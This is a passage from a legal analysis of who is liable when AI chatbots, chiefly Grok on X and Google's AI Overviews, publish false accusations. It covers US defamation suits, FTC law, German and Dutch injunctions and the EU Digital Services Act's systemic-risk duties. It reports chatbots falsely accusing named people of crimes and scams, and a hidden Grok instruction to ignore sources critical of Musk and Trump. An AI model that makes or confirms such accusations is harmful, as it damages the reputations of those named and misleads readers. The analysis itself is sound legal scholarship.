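The second case has gone better for the plaintiff so far. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools. The statements falsely linked him to sexual assaults, criminal convictions and the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true. On 24 July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case, rejecting Google's arguments that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, fault or damage (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck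 v. Google LLC*). Google's arguments did not include Section 230.

The plaintiff needed to show little to win that ruling, because at this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether success is possible and must accept reasonable allegations as true. Google had also agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory. According to Claims Journal, Starbuck had earlier brought and dropped a similar case against Meta, so that case produced no ruling on the merits.

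Google relied heavily on Walters, but Adams explained why that case did not control her decision. The Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including testimony about the warnings Riehl saw. Adams did not yet know which warnings Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. The two decisions are therefore compatible, and Google could still win with the same defences once the parties have gathered evidence.

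### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

Fault is the hardest part of a defamation claim to apply to a chatbot. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

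These rules assume that somebody considered the statement before publishing it. A public figure suing an organisation has to show that the people responsible for the publication, such as a newspaper's reporter or editor, had the required state of mind. Nobody at the operator reads Grok's reply before it appears, and a language model has no legally recognised state of mind. The plaintiff therefore has to look for fault in how people designed and instructed the system before the reply, or in how they responded to complaints after it.

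Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT to the public knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. The court rejected this argument because it would make a company liable for every false answer, no matter how careful the company had been. The court wanted evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and Walters had none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not dispute this.

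General figures on Grok's error rate would probably fail for the same reason. A plaintiff would do better to identify a precaution the company could have taken. The obvious comparison is Community Notes, where the company's own note-writing program checks the sources of every draft it submits. The plaintiff could ask why a public reply accusing someone of a crime gets no such check. The company might answer that the check takes too long for a service that replies within a minute, and a jury would have to decide whether the speed was worth the risk.

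Judges may also be unsympathetic to a company that blames its own automation. In Bouck, Meta argued that no person had noticed anything suspicious about the scam ads because software had reviewed them. In the March ruling, Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not claim ignorance because of it. Goldman criticised this reasoning as superficial because it leaves unclear when a company should be considered to know what its software has processed. The question also matters for Grok, which may have retrieved a page that contradicts its verdict.

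Fault would be easier to show if a plaintiff could trace a false statement to a human instruction like the one that shielded Musk and Trump in February 2025. Starbuck alleges something similar against Google, but part of his evidence is a statement by Google's AI that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it without evidence. A chatbot's description of its own design is weak evidence, and dated system prompts or internal messages would be far stronger.

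### What changes after a complaint

A complaint gives the company's staff a chance to learn that a statement is false. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two lawyers at White & Case, predicts that courts will treat a failure to act after notice as evidence of reckless disregard. For users' posts, by contrast, a service can usually ignore a complaint and keep its immunity.

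Starbuck's case depends heavily on this. He first complained about Google's chatbot in public posts on X in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later, she told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received written complaints from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit date from 14 August or later.

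Courts generally judge a publisher's state of mind at the time of publication, so a later complaint doesn't prove what the company's staff knew when the chatbot's reply went out. Refusing to retract the reply can still support an inference of malice. If the chatbot then repeats the accusation to someone else, that is a new publication, made after the company was warned.

Starbuck still has to prove that the warning reached the right people and covered the relevant statements. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which falsehoods they listed. She also left open whether the legal department counts as responsible for what Google's AI publishes. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how to fix the problem, but cited no case requiring him to.

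Correcting Grok in a thread would probably give the company much weaker notice than a letter that identifies the reply and explains why it is false. Grok may reply with an apology, but this does not show that any employee saw the correction. A letter creates a better record and may also preserve a claim for punitive damages. Walters lost his partly because he had not asked for a retraction.

### A private answer and a public reply

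A false accusation can be defamatory even if only one person other than the accused reads it, as in a private chatbot answer. But a public reply is easier to prove and can do more damage.

A person injured by what a chatbot says in private chats may never find out what it said. Starbuck could describe only two people who had approached him about the accusations, and he did not name them. To show that the false information had reached a larger audience, he relied on output from Google's AI stating that it had given such information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust the same system he accused of constantly lying. Adams accepted that the number might be right, but Starbuck will eventually need real evidence.

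A reply on X has a fixed text, a time and a view count. The people who answered it are visible and may be able to say whether they believed it. Adams also cited a federal appeals ruling that courts presume publication of an article in a circulated periodical without proof that anyone read it. A public thread is more like a periodical than a private chat is, although a court might want some evidence that people had opened the thread.

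The defence that worked in Walters is also harder to use for a public Grok reply. Riehl was a single reader with unusual knowledge of both the foundation and ChatGPT's flaws. A Grok reply may reach hundreds of people who know nothing about the subject. Some may never have used Grok or read its warnings, and a screenshot leaves out any warning that appeared elsewhere. If even a few readers reasonably took the accusation as fact, the company could not rely on the scepticism of the person who asked.

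But a public setting also gives the company some arguments. Readers can see that a bot wrote the reply, and they may know about its past mistakes. Other users can contradict it in the same thread. If the person suing tagged Grok, the company could argue that they invited the statement. The harm done by the reply may also be hard to separate from the harm done by the original post, which usually has many more readers and which X can host without liability.

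Most replies get so few views that a lawsuit would make little financial sense. View counts are a poor measure of harm, though, because a false accusation seen by 20 people can do serious damage if one of them is the victim's employer. Some states presume that certain accusations, such as of a serious crime, cause damage, while others, including Tennessee, require proof of actual harm. Adams found that Starbuck's account of his emotional distress was enough for his case to continue under either rule.

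### Consumer protection and the FTC

Defamation law has no remedy for someone who believed a wrong verdict about a war video, since the verdict did not damage that person's reputation. Consumer protection law might offer one through Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Villanueva argues that Section 5 fits Grok better than Section 230 does, because it lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examine how X presents the chatbot and how much trust that presentation encourages.

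A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something that could affect their decisions. A misleading omission can be enough, even without a false statement. In 2025, the FTC took action over an AI detection tool whose seller allegedly lacked evidence for the accuracy it advertised. If X advertised Grok as a reliable way to check disputed footage, the FTC could ask for the tests behind that claim.

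The FTC's case would be harder to make if X only placed Grok beside disputed posts and let people ask it questions. Villanueva thinks the design alone may lead users to believe that Grok is reliable. X would respond that it warns users and that chatbots are widely known to make mistakes. The FTC would need evidence of what users understood, perhaps from a survey. Because tagging Grok is now a paid feature, the FTC could also ask whether misleading claims about accuracy persuaded people to subscribe.

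A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Villanueva suggests that a bad verification tool could meet this test during a crisis, when people have little time to check its answers. An unfairness claim seems weaker than a deception claim, because being misinformed about a distant war rarely causes a reader measurable harm, and many readers can look for another source. X could also cite the experiment in which AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate.

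Section 230 would be less of an obstacle to a case about the company's own promises. In Martin v. Care.com (2025), parents sued a website that had advertised its background checks, after a nanny they hired through it allegedly injured their baby. An Illinois appeals court let their claims proceed because the company could avoid liability by not misleading its customers, without moderating anything that caregivers posted. The parents sued privately under state law, so customers may not have to wait for the FTC to act.

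Vague promises are unlikely to make a platform liable. In Bouck, the investors also argued that Meta had breached a contract because its terms of service prohibited scam ads. Seeborg found that the terms set rules for users and described Meta's aims without promising any concrete action. A lawsuit based on a general boast that a chatbot seeks the truth would probably fail in the same way, while a specific statement about its accuracy would be easier to challenge.

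The FTC also has to choose to bring the case. It has said there is no AI exemption from consumer protection law, but it has since reopened and set aside a 2024 order involving an AI tool on the grounds that the order "unduly burdens AI innovation". The First Amendment also limits what the FTC could demand. The agency has far more power over a company's advertising than over what the company says about a political dispute, so it could more easily challenge claims about Grok's reliability than Grok's verdicts.

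Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. An FTC order might require X to change how it describes Grok or add clearer warnings, but it would not decide whether a particular accusation was false. The innocent man in the assault video would still have to bring his own defamation case.

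## Liability in Europe: the reply as the operator's own statement

Judging by the rulings so far, someone Grok wrongly accuses has a better chance of stopping the accusation in Germany than in the United States. EU law also protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but less broadly than Section 230 does. In two cases, German courts treated text written by an AI as a statement by the company that runs it.

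### The hosting exemption

The protection comes from Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation on online intermediaries. It applies to a service that stores information "provided by a recipient of the service", which on X means a user. The service is not liable as long as it doesn't know that the information is illegal. Once it knows, it keeps the protection only if it promptly removes the information or blocks access to it. In claims for damages, the protection can also end when the service knows of facts that make the illegality apparent.

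The main difference from the American rule is that a complaint can end the platform's protection. X's Dublin company is protected at first if it hosts a post that wrongly names a man as the attacker in a video. It may lose that protection if he sends a complaint that makes the illegality clear and the company doesn't act. Under Section 230, his complaint would usually not affect a platform's protection.

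A company that loses the exemption is liable only if national law makes it liable. Article 6(4) preserves courts' power to order a company to stop or prevent an infringement, even if the company keeps the exemption.

The exemption covers Grok's replies only if a user supplied them. A person who tags Grok and asks "Is this true?" supplies a question but none of the answer. The company has a better argument when the user dictates the content, for example by telling Grok to repeat a particular accusation. Grok finds evidence in websites and posts, but it selects what to use and writes the conclusion. Since a 2010 case about Google's advertising, the EU's Court of Justice has also limited the exemption to services whose role is technical, automatic and passive. Grok works automatically, but its role is hardly passive when it writes the verdicts.

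A more promising argument for X's Dublin company is that the group's AI business is the user behind the @grok account and the Dublin company merely stores that user's posts. Article 6(2) removes the exemption when the user acts under the host's authority or control. The Dublin company does not own the AI business, but the same parent controls both, and X built Grok into its service. Even if a court accepted the argument, the AI business would still be responsible for the text.

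European courts have come at these questions from several directions, and only the Hamburg case concerns a text reply on X.

| Ruling | Disputed output | Legal basis | How the court classed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Google AI Overview | Unlawful obstruction | Liability possible in principle | Dismissed, because the text was not false |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Grok reply on X | An association's reputation | xAI's statement, at least by adoption | Injunction |
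| Amsterdam, 26 March 2026 | Sexual images made with Grok | Data protection and tort | Left open | Injunction |
| Munich, 28 May 2026 | Google AI Overviews | Two companies' reputation | Google's own statement | Injunction on most points |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | Google's AI summaries | Trade marks and competition | A new format for search results | Dismissed |

### Campact v. xAI

Campact is a German association that organises political campaigns. On 6 August 2025, Grok answered a user on X with a list of German institutions that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list named three environmental groups, an energy think tank and Campact. Grok wrote that a high share of Campact's money came from federal funds. It gave its sources only as "Tagesschau", a television news programme, and "Bundestag reports".

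Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. It asked the Hamburg Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) for a preliminary injunction, a quick order that applies until a court can examine the case fully. The court granted it on 23 September under file number 324 O 461/25. It did not hold a hearing, partly because the reply was still online.

LG Hamburg (2025) first found that it could hear the case because Grok had written in German, under a German post, about a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a law firm's summary, notes that the court relied on these features and not on X's general availability in Germany.

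German law requires whoever spreads a damaging factual claim to show that it is true, whereas an American plaintiff generally has to show that it is false. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on whether the claim was true, so the court treated it as false without investigating Campact's finances itself.

The judges also rejected the idea that readers take a bot's posts less seriously. They reasoned that users will give Grok's statements special factual weight because Grok tells them the statements are based on facts. The court cited no evidence about readers to support this. In the Penn State experiment, people trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally, which supports the view that readers don't discount a machine's verdict but doesn't support the claim that they give it extra weight.

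The court held xAI responsible as the operator of the account. It added that xAI had "in any case" adopted the statement by presenting it there. German courts developed the doctrine of adoption for other people's content. A website operator that visibly takes responsibility for such content is liable for it as if it had written it. By saying "in any case", the judges avoided deciding whether text from xAI's own model could count as someone else's content.

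The order prohibits xAI from repeating the claim. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention if the court cannot collect the fine. xAI also had to pay the costs of the proceedings. The court valued the dispute at €10,000.

According to heise's *LG Hamburg*, when journalists tested Grok after the order, it correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact. Its answer noted that false claims were circulating, but it mentioned its own part only when asked. Grok also wrote that it adjusted its answers to comply with the law, a claim only xAI's staff could confirm. xAI could still contest the order, and heise pointed out that only a judgment in full proceedings could set a precedent. No such judgment is publicly known.

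The Hamburg order identifies the company responsible for a Grok reply, but it doesn't discuss the DSA, so it doesn't explain why the hosting exemption should not protect that company.

### The Munich judgment on Google

Eight months later, the Munich Regional Court I considered the exemption in a case (26 O 869/26) about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as very unusual.

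A publishing company that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 brought the case with one of its subsidiaries. In January 2026, someone searched for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, accused it of luring customers into subscription traps and suggested what victims could do. The AI had mixed up the publishers with other companies. Its first source, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publishers.

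The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form, so they submitted the complaint again. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later searches produced different summaries with a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

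Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information and had to act only when someone showed it an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted this argument for ordinary search results in 2018 and had limited Google's responsibility for autocomplete suggestions in 2013.

LG München I (2026) refused to extend these rules to Google's AI overview. The AI had answered the question in its own words, under headings that appeared in none of the sources. Above all, the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Search engines get lenient treatment because they cannot check the whole web and because people need them to use the internet. But the court reasoned that Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it, and that people can search perfectly well without the summary.

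Google's other defence was that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could have discovered the truth. German press law already applies this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read no further. The court also thought the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. In Walters v. OpenAI, by contrast, warnings about ChatGPT's mistakes helped the company win.

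The hosting exemption failed because Google had created the statement rather than only hosting it, which made Google directly liable. The publishers also did not have to show that Google had been careless, because an injunction of this kind requires no proof of fault. The judges noted that Article 6(4) would have allowed an injunction even if the exemption had applied.

They also saw that the exemption would leave nobody answerable for a false claim that took some research to disprove. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never accused them, and Google would only have to remove obvious violations.

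The court left open whether the duty to check an AI's text begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. But it ruled that a company cannot limit its checks to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this may matter more in practice than the question of authorship.

Some of the accusations counted as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims, but Google's interest in expressing them carried less weight because an algorithm had produced them and they did not reflect a person's convictions. They also rested on a false connection to the other companies. This could matter for Grok, whose verdicts often combine a factual finding with a judgement about someone's honesty.

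The publishers lost on two points. The court ruled that the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it. It also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw but the AI had not stated.

Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. As of 12 June, the judgment was not final. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* adds that the decision is provisional in any case, because the court issued it in preliminary proceedings.

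### From a search summary to a reply on X

Much of the Munich reasoning fits Grok's replies at least as well. Grok answers in its own words, often with a plain yes or no. X operated for years without Grok. The operator can also compare a reply with the pages Grok retrieved, if it has kept them.

The point about front pages is even stronger on X, because most of Grok's answers neither name nor link a source, while Google puts links beside its summaries. Readers who see an answer in a screenshot can't click on anything. TCI Law is especially concerned about people who encounter an AI without choosing to use one, because they may be less alert to its mistakes. When someone tags Grok in a thread, the other readers are in that position.

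The argument about claims that appear in no source covers only some of Grok's errors. If Grok confuses two people with similar names, its reply is like the Google summary. If it confirms a false accusation in the post above, the claim came from a user, whom the injured person can sue. The Hamburg approach is more useful in that case, because a company can adopt a claim that began elsewhere. Whether it has done so would depend largely on the wording. "Yes, this is true" looks like adoption, while "the post claims this, but I found no confirmation" probably does not.

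Evidence is easier to collect on X. Google's text changed between searches, and the publishers had to rely on saved copies and emails to prove what had appeared. Campact could give the court the web address of a single post.

### Arguments against treating AI text as the company's own

Four days after the Munich judgment, a court in Berlin described the same Google product differently. A company that sells branded perfumes had asked the court to stop Google's AI from listing cheap imitations when users asked for them. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application. It held that a reasonably informed user sees an AI summary as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. In its view, material published by others determined the answer, and Google did not influence the choice of sources.

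The two courts applied different tests. Under trade mark law, the Berlin judges had to decide whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, not whether it had made a false accusation. A reader can understand that Google isn't selling imitation perfume and still hold it responsible for calling an honest business a scam. But the courts' descriptions of how users see the summaries are hard to reconcile, and a higher court may have to choose between them.

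The Berlin reasoning would be harder to apply to Grok. Its answers appear as posts from an account with its own name, with no list of search results underneath. xAI also could not easily argue that outside sources alone determine what Grok says, because it has repeatedly rewritten Grok's instructions on political subjects.

Grünecker warns that strict liability for AI text would make companies too cautious, and TCI Law points out that the safest course would be to stop an AI from saying anything negative about people or companies. Such an AI could not tell a user that a suspicious email was a phishing attempt. On X, a bot that avoided all accusations would also be unable to tell people that an accusation was false. A duty to check AI text after a complaint would do less of this damage, but the check would come too late for most readers of a thread.

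Grünecker also cites the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as having authored everything their models generate. But the code is not binding and deals with transparency and risk management, so it is weak evidence about who should be held responsible for a false accusation.

The companies behind Grok have argued more directly that the user creates the output and Grok is only a tool. They made this argument when Offlimits, a foundation that combats online abuse, sued in the Netherlands over sexual images. In Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026), the judge considered the argument irrelevant because a court can issue an injunction whether or not the company is liable. xAI controlled what the image generator could do, so it was the right party to prevent unlawful images.

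The judge prohibited xAI from producing sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. X Corp. and the Dublin company may not offer Grok as part of X while it breaches the ban. Unlike the Hamburg order, this one covered both the operator and the platform. But the judge called xAI an "internet intermediary", which fits poorly with the idea that Grok's output is xAI's own statement.

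### Russmedia and the limits of the exemption

The EU's highest court has not yet decided who the author of AI text is, but it has recently narrowed the hosting exemption. The case involved Russmedia, which runs an online marketplace in Romania. An unknown person placed an advertisement there that used a woman's photographs and phone number and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

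A Romanian court found Russmedia liable, a second court treated it as a protected host, and a third asked the Court of Justice for guidance. According to eucrim, Russmedia argued that its role was purely technical, although it reserved the right to use what its customers posted. On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the company was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement (CJEU, 2025). A controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data.

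The court held that platforms cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, so it did not need to find that Russmedia had been too active to count as a host. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as a departure from long-standing case law because it requires checks before users' content goes online. The case concerned the older e-Commerce Directive, but Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) notes that Article 6 of the DSA now contains the same exemption.

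A person named in Grok's verdict could bring a data protection claim without settling who authored the reply, because the exemption would not block the claim even if the reply counted as user content. The same reasoning could expose X to data protection claims over the disputed post, even if X removed it quickly. Russmedia took the advertisement down within an hour and still could not rely on the exemption.

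It is uncertain how far the ruling extends. Woods (2025) notes that some commentators think it reshapes the duties of online services, while others doubt that it applies widely. According to a commentary on LexBlog, the ruling should be read with caution because the case involved a marketplace, sensitive data and a severe breach of privacy. It would apply much less obviously to a false claim about someone's job. The GDPR also protects only individuals. The Munich court did not apply it to the publishers, and Campact could not have relied on it either.

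### Chatbot errors in Canada and China

Two of the best-known rulings from outside the EU and the United States concern chatbots that misinformed the person asking. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misled about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

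In a case that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for a company whose chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised compensation if the information was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI cannot make legal commitments of its own. It also declined to apply strict product liability and instead asked whether the company had been at fault. It found no fault, because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

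The Hangzhou case is closer to Walters than to the German cases, because the company's precautions decided the outcome. But the Hangzhou user had chosen the chatbot and could read its warnings, unlike many readers of an AI's public verdict on a post.

### What an injunction leaves undone

The DSA applies throughout the EU, but the Hamburg and Munich courts based their orders on German law, and other member states have their own rules on reputation and proof. The Munich court nevertheless refused to limit its ban to Germany, because EU rules require other member states to recognise such decisions. This EU-wide recognition helps much less against a company in the United States, where the SPEECH Act of 2010 bars courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free speech standards.

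The publishers and Campact won injunctions, which forbid repeating the statements but don't compensate for customers or donors they may have lost. German tort law generally requires fault for damages, so a plaintiff seeking money would have to show that someone was careless, even though no person wrote the sentence. The injunction cases avoided that problem.

Even preventing repetition is difficult when a model writes a new answer each time. Google argued that the publishers no longer needed an order because the false summaries had disappeared. The Munich judges disagreed, because Google had not signed a binding promise and could not rule out that its system would repeat the accusations. German courts usually apply an injunction to new wording with the same core meaning, but the injured party first has to find the new reply.

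Someone must also have a right to sue. Campact could go to court because Grok had named it, but in both Germany and the United States, a wrong verdict about a war video usually gives nobody a claim for injury to reputation. In EU law, such errors fall mainly under the DSA's systemic-risk rules, which the European Commission enforces against the platform.

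## What the Digital Services Act requires of the platform

The DSA's rules on systemic risk require the largest platforms to identify and reduce the harm their services could do to society, even if no one has a claim in court. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine platforms that do this badly. In April 2023 the Commission designated X a very large online platform, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and X reports more than 94 million.

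These duties concern how a company runs its service, so they apply to X whether or not the hosting exemption protects it from liability for a particular reply.

### From risk assessment to fine

Under Article 34, a platform must assess its "systemic risks" once a year. These can come from the way people use the service, or from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, sets out the kinds of risk that count:

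- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

A platform must also assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The law does not define "critical impact", but a chatbot that publicly rules on disputed posts seems a clear case. Before letting users tag Grok in March 2025, X therefore ought to have considered what would happen if Grok wrongly confirmed a fake video during a war. A new assessment for every edit to the system prompt would be impractical, but an assessment should at least cover who can change the prompt and who checks the change, because a single edit in May 2025 made Grok bring up "white genocide" for hours.

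Article 35 then requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found. The company chooses the measures. X could attach displayed Community Notes to Grok replies that contradict them, run a second check on any accusation against a named person, or stop Grok from judging footage in the first hours of a crisis. The last measure would also have blocked Grok's correct answers about the school in Minab.

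Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the platform's expense. X submitted audit reports in September 2024 and September 2025. In *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X for other reasons, the European Commission wrote that it need not accept an audit's outcome at face value, particularly when the auditor reached no conclusion on matters already under investigation. An audit may therefore be less informative about the features that most concern regulators.

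Article 40 lets researchers who study systemic risks request any data that is publicly visible on the platform, in real time where technically possible. Grok's replies are public posts, so this should cover them, and it would be a much better source than the commercial tool that Wack and Warren had to use. A separate procedure lets vetted researchers apply for data that is not public, which could include the search results and prompts behind a verdict. Regulators can also require the company to explain how its algorithms work. All this depends on what the company has kept. Article 34 requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for three years, but it doesn't clearly require them to store the inputs to every chatbot reply.

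Article 42 requires platforms to publish their risk and audit reports, though they may first remove confidential information. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) describes these as rare documents in which technology companies publicly confront the risks they may pose to society. The public versions can have large gaps. For example, several entries in the list of new safety measures in X's 2025 report are blank.

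Getting a report before the company publishes it is harder still. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) concerned a risk report by a large social media company. The Commission had treated such reports as confidential in general, without examining this one. The Ombudsman called this maladministration and recommended the widest possible access.

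If a platform fails to meet these duties, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can add daily penalties if the platform doesn't comply with a decision. A platform can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments, much like a settlement.

### What X left out of its reports

X has published three annual reports, and none mentions Grok or assesses it as a risk, according to Vergnolle. The third covers July 2024 to June 2025, which includes the launch of public tagging, the prompt edit about South Africa and Grok's errors about the fake airport video.

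In that report, X (2025) states that all products go through safety checks before launch and that it has a process for identifying features with a critical impact on systemic risks. The report's list of features that users engage with includes posts, Community Notes, live audio rooms and paid subscriptions. If X assessed Grok separately before launch, it has not made that assessment public.

X could argue that the report covers only the service the Dublin company provides, and that another company in the group makes Grok. Vergnolle's conclusion that Grok is either part of that service or a related system is a strong answer, because Article 34 expressly covers related systems. It would be odd if these did not include an account that answers questions inside X's own threads, using X's posts as evidence. Vergnolle also points out that self-assessment means little if a platform can choose which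 of its products to assess, and wants the Commission to set clear limits.

A more general weakness may help to explain the omission. *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examines how platforms' second round of reports dealt with elections and civic discourse. It concludes that the platforms still see these risks mainly as the work of "bad actors". X takes the same view in its third report, which describes people who misuse the service and offline problems that carry over to it. An assessment built around hostile users can easily miss a false statement that the platform's own corporate group publishes in answer to an honest question.

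Later events have also undermined X's risk ratings. Vergnolle found that one of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, users used Grok to make at least 23,000 such images and spread them on X. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Whether a lawful mistake can be a systemic risk

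Most wrong verdicts break no law, but Article 34 can still cover them. Illegal content is only one of its categories of risk. Another covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse and elections, even if nothing illegal causes them.

Scale is a more serious obstacle. In November 2025, the Commission and national regulators published their first overview of systemic risks. According to eucrim, the overview says these risks concern a platform's design, functioning and large-scale effects rather than individual pieces of content. Grok's mistake about the giant anaconda would therefore not count as a systemic risk. Regulators would need to find a pattern of errors, or a design feature that makes serious errors likely.

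Elections are the clearest case. Suppose a fake recording of a candidate spreads two days before a vote, and Grok says it is real in a third of its replies, about as often as it did with the airport video. Voters could not wait for a correction, and the company could have foreseen the problem from Grok's record with new footage. The February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump is another example, because that one hidden sentence could have slanted many political answers at once.

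The argument from fundamental rights is harder to make. A false accusation affects a person's private life and reputation, but a single accusation is an individual injury, which national courts already deal with. The harm becomes systemic if the platform's design keeps producing false accusations. If people regularly ask Grok to name strangers in photographs, and X lets it answer without a further check, X can foresee that Grok will sometimes name the wrong person. Freedom of information is also a fundamental right, and a bot that often calls true reports false could damage it.

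X could fairly reply that most Grok replies have very small audiences and that AI fact-checks can make people's beliefs more accurate. Both are reasons to rate the risk lower, but they don't justify leaving it out of the assessment. The benefits also matter when X chooses its safeguards, because a measure that stopped Grok from addressing any contested subject could do more harm than good.

No EU court is known to have ruled on whether wrong chatbot verdicts can be a systemic risk, but regulators seem open to the idea. In their overview, they named threats to democratic processes among the main risks and said that generative AI often made such risks worse, according to Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025).

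### How the Commission tests a risk assessment

Two recent cases against other companies suggest what the Commission would look for in an assessment of Grok. The findings in both cases are preliminary, so the companies can still respond before the Commission decides whether to fine them.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026) concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing a user more videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Each video may be lawful and comply with TikTok's rules, but the Commission objects to the effect of seeing one after another. It is therefore already applying these duties to harm from lawful content.

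*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compared the finding with TikTok's own report. TikTok acknowledged the risk but gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also included excessive use and social comparison. It said little about what the feed showed people after they watched a first video. TikTok's main safeguard spaces out similar videos that don't break its rules, but to justify a lower risk rating, the company cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking them, which could not show whether the safeguard worked.

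X would make the same mistake if it used general statistics on deleted posts to show that Grok's verdicts were under control. Pointing to Community Notes would not be much better, because few of the posts that people ask Grok about are shown with a note.

The Meta finding is about illegal content, namely scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, says that Meta did not properly assess how severe and probable the risk was, and that it paid too little attention to scammers' repeated tactics, such as AI-generated images of public figures praising an investment. The risk stayed largely the same over Meta's first four annual reports, and the Commission thinks Meta failed to learn from this. The Commission wants Meta to use the best available evidence and scientific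 information about the scammers' methods.

By this standard, X could not treat Grok's known failures, such as its repeated mistakes about war footage, as surprises. An assessment that left them out would have much the same defects as Meta's.

### What an adequate assessment would measure

X already has a method that it could apply to Grok. For each risk, X estimates the probability and severity of harm. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be repaired. X then multiplies the result by a score for the strength of its safeguards to calculate the remaining risk. The table applies each factor to verdicts.

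| Factor in X's method | What X could measure for Grok | Outside evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Share of wrong verdicts, by subject, language and type of media | Before a note appeared, 31% of replies confirmed the fake airport video |
| Gravity of the harm | Wrong verdicts that accuse a named person or mislead voters | Individual cases only |
| Reach | EU views of wrong verdicts, including the few that spread widely | Median of 44 impressions, for right and wrong replies together |
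| Scope for repair | Time until correction, and how many of the original readers see it | No known figures |
| Strength of safeguards | Error rates with and without each safeguard | Grok's replies improved after the note on the airport video |

X should report separate error rates for different kinds of questions. Suppose 90% of questions concern settled facts and Grok gets 2% of them wrong, while 10% concern breaking news and it gets 30% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 4.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%), which could look acceptable even though Grok fails badly in emergencies. X should also count false claims that Grok confirmed separately from true claims that it rejected, because they cause different harms.

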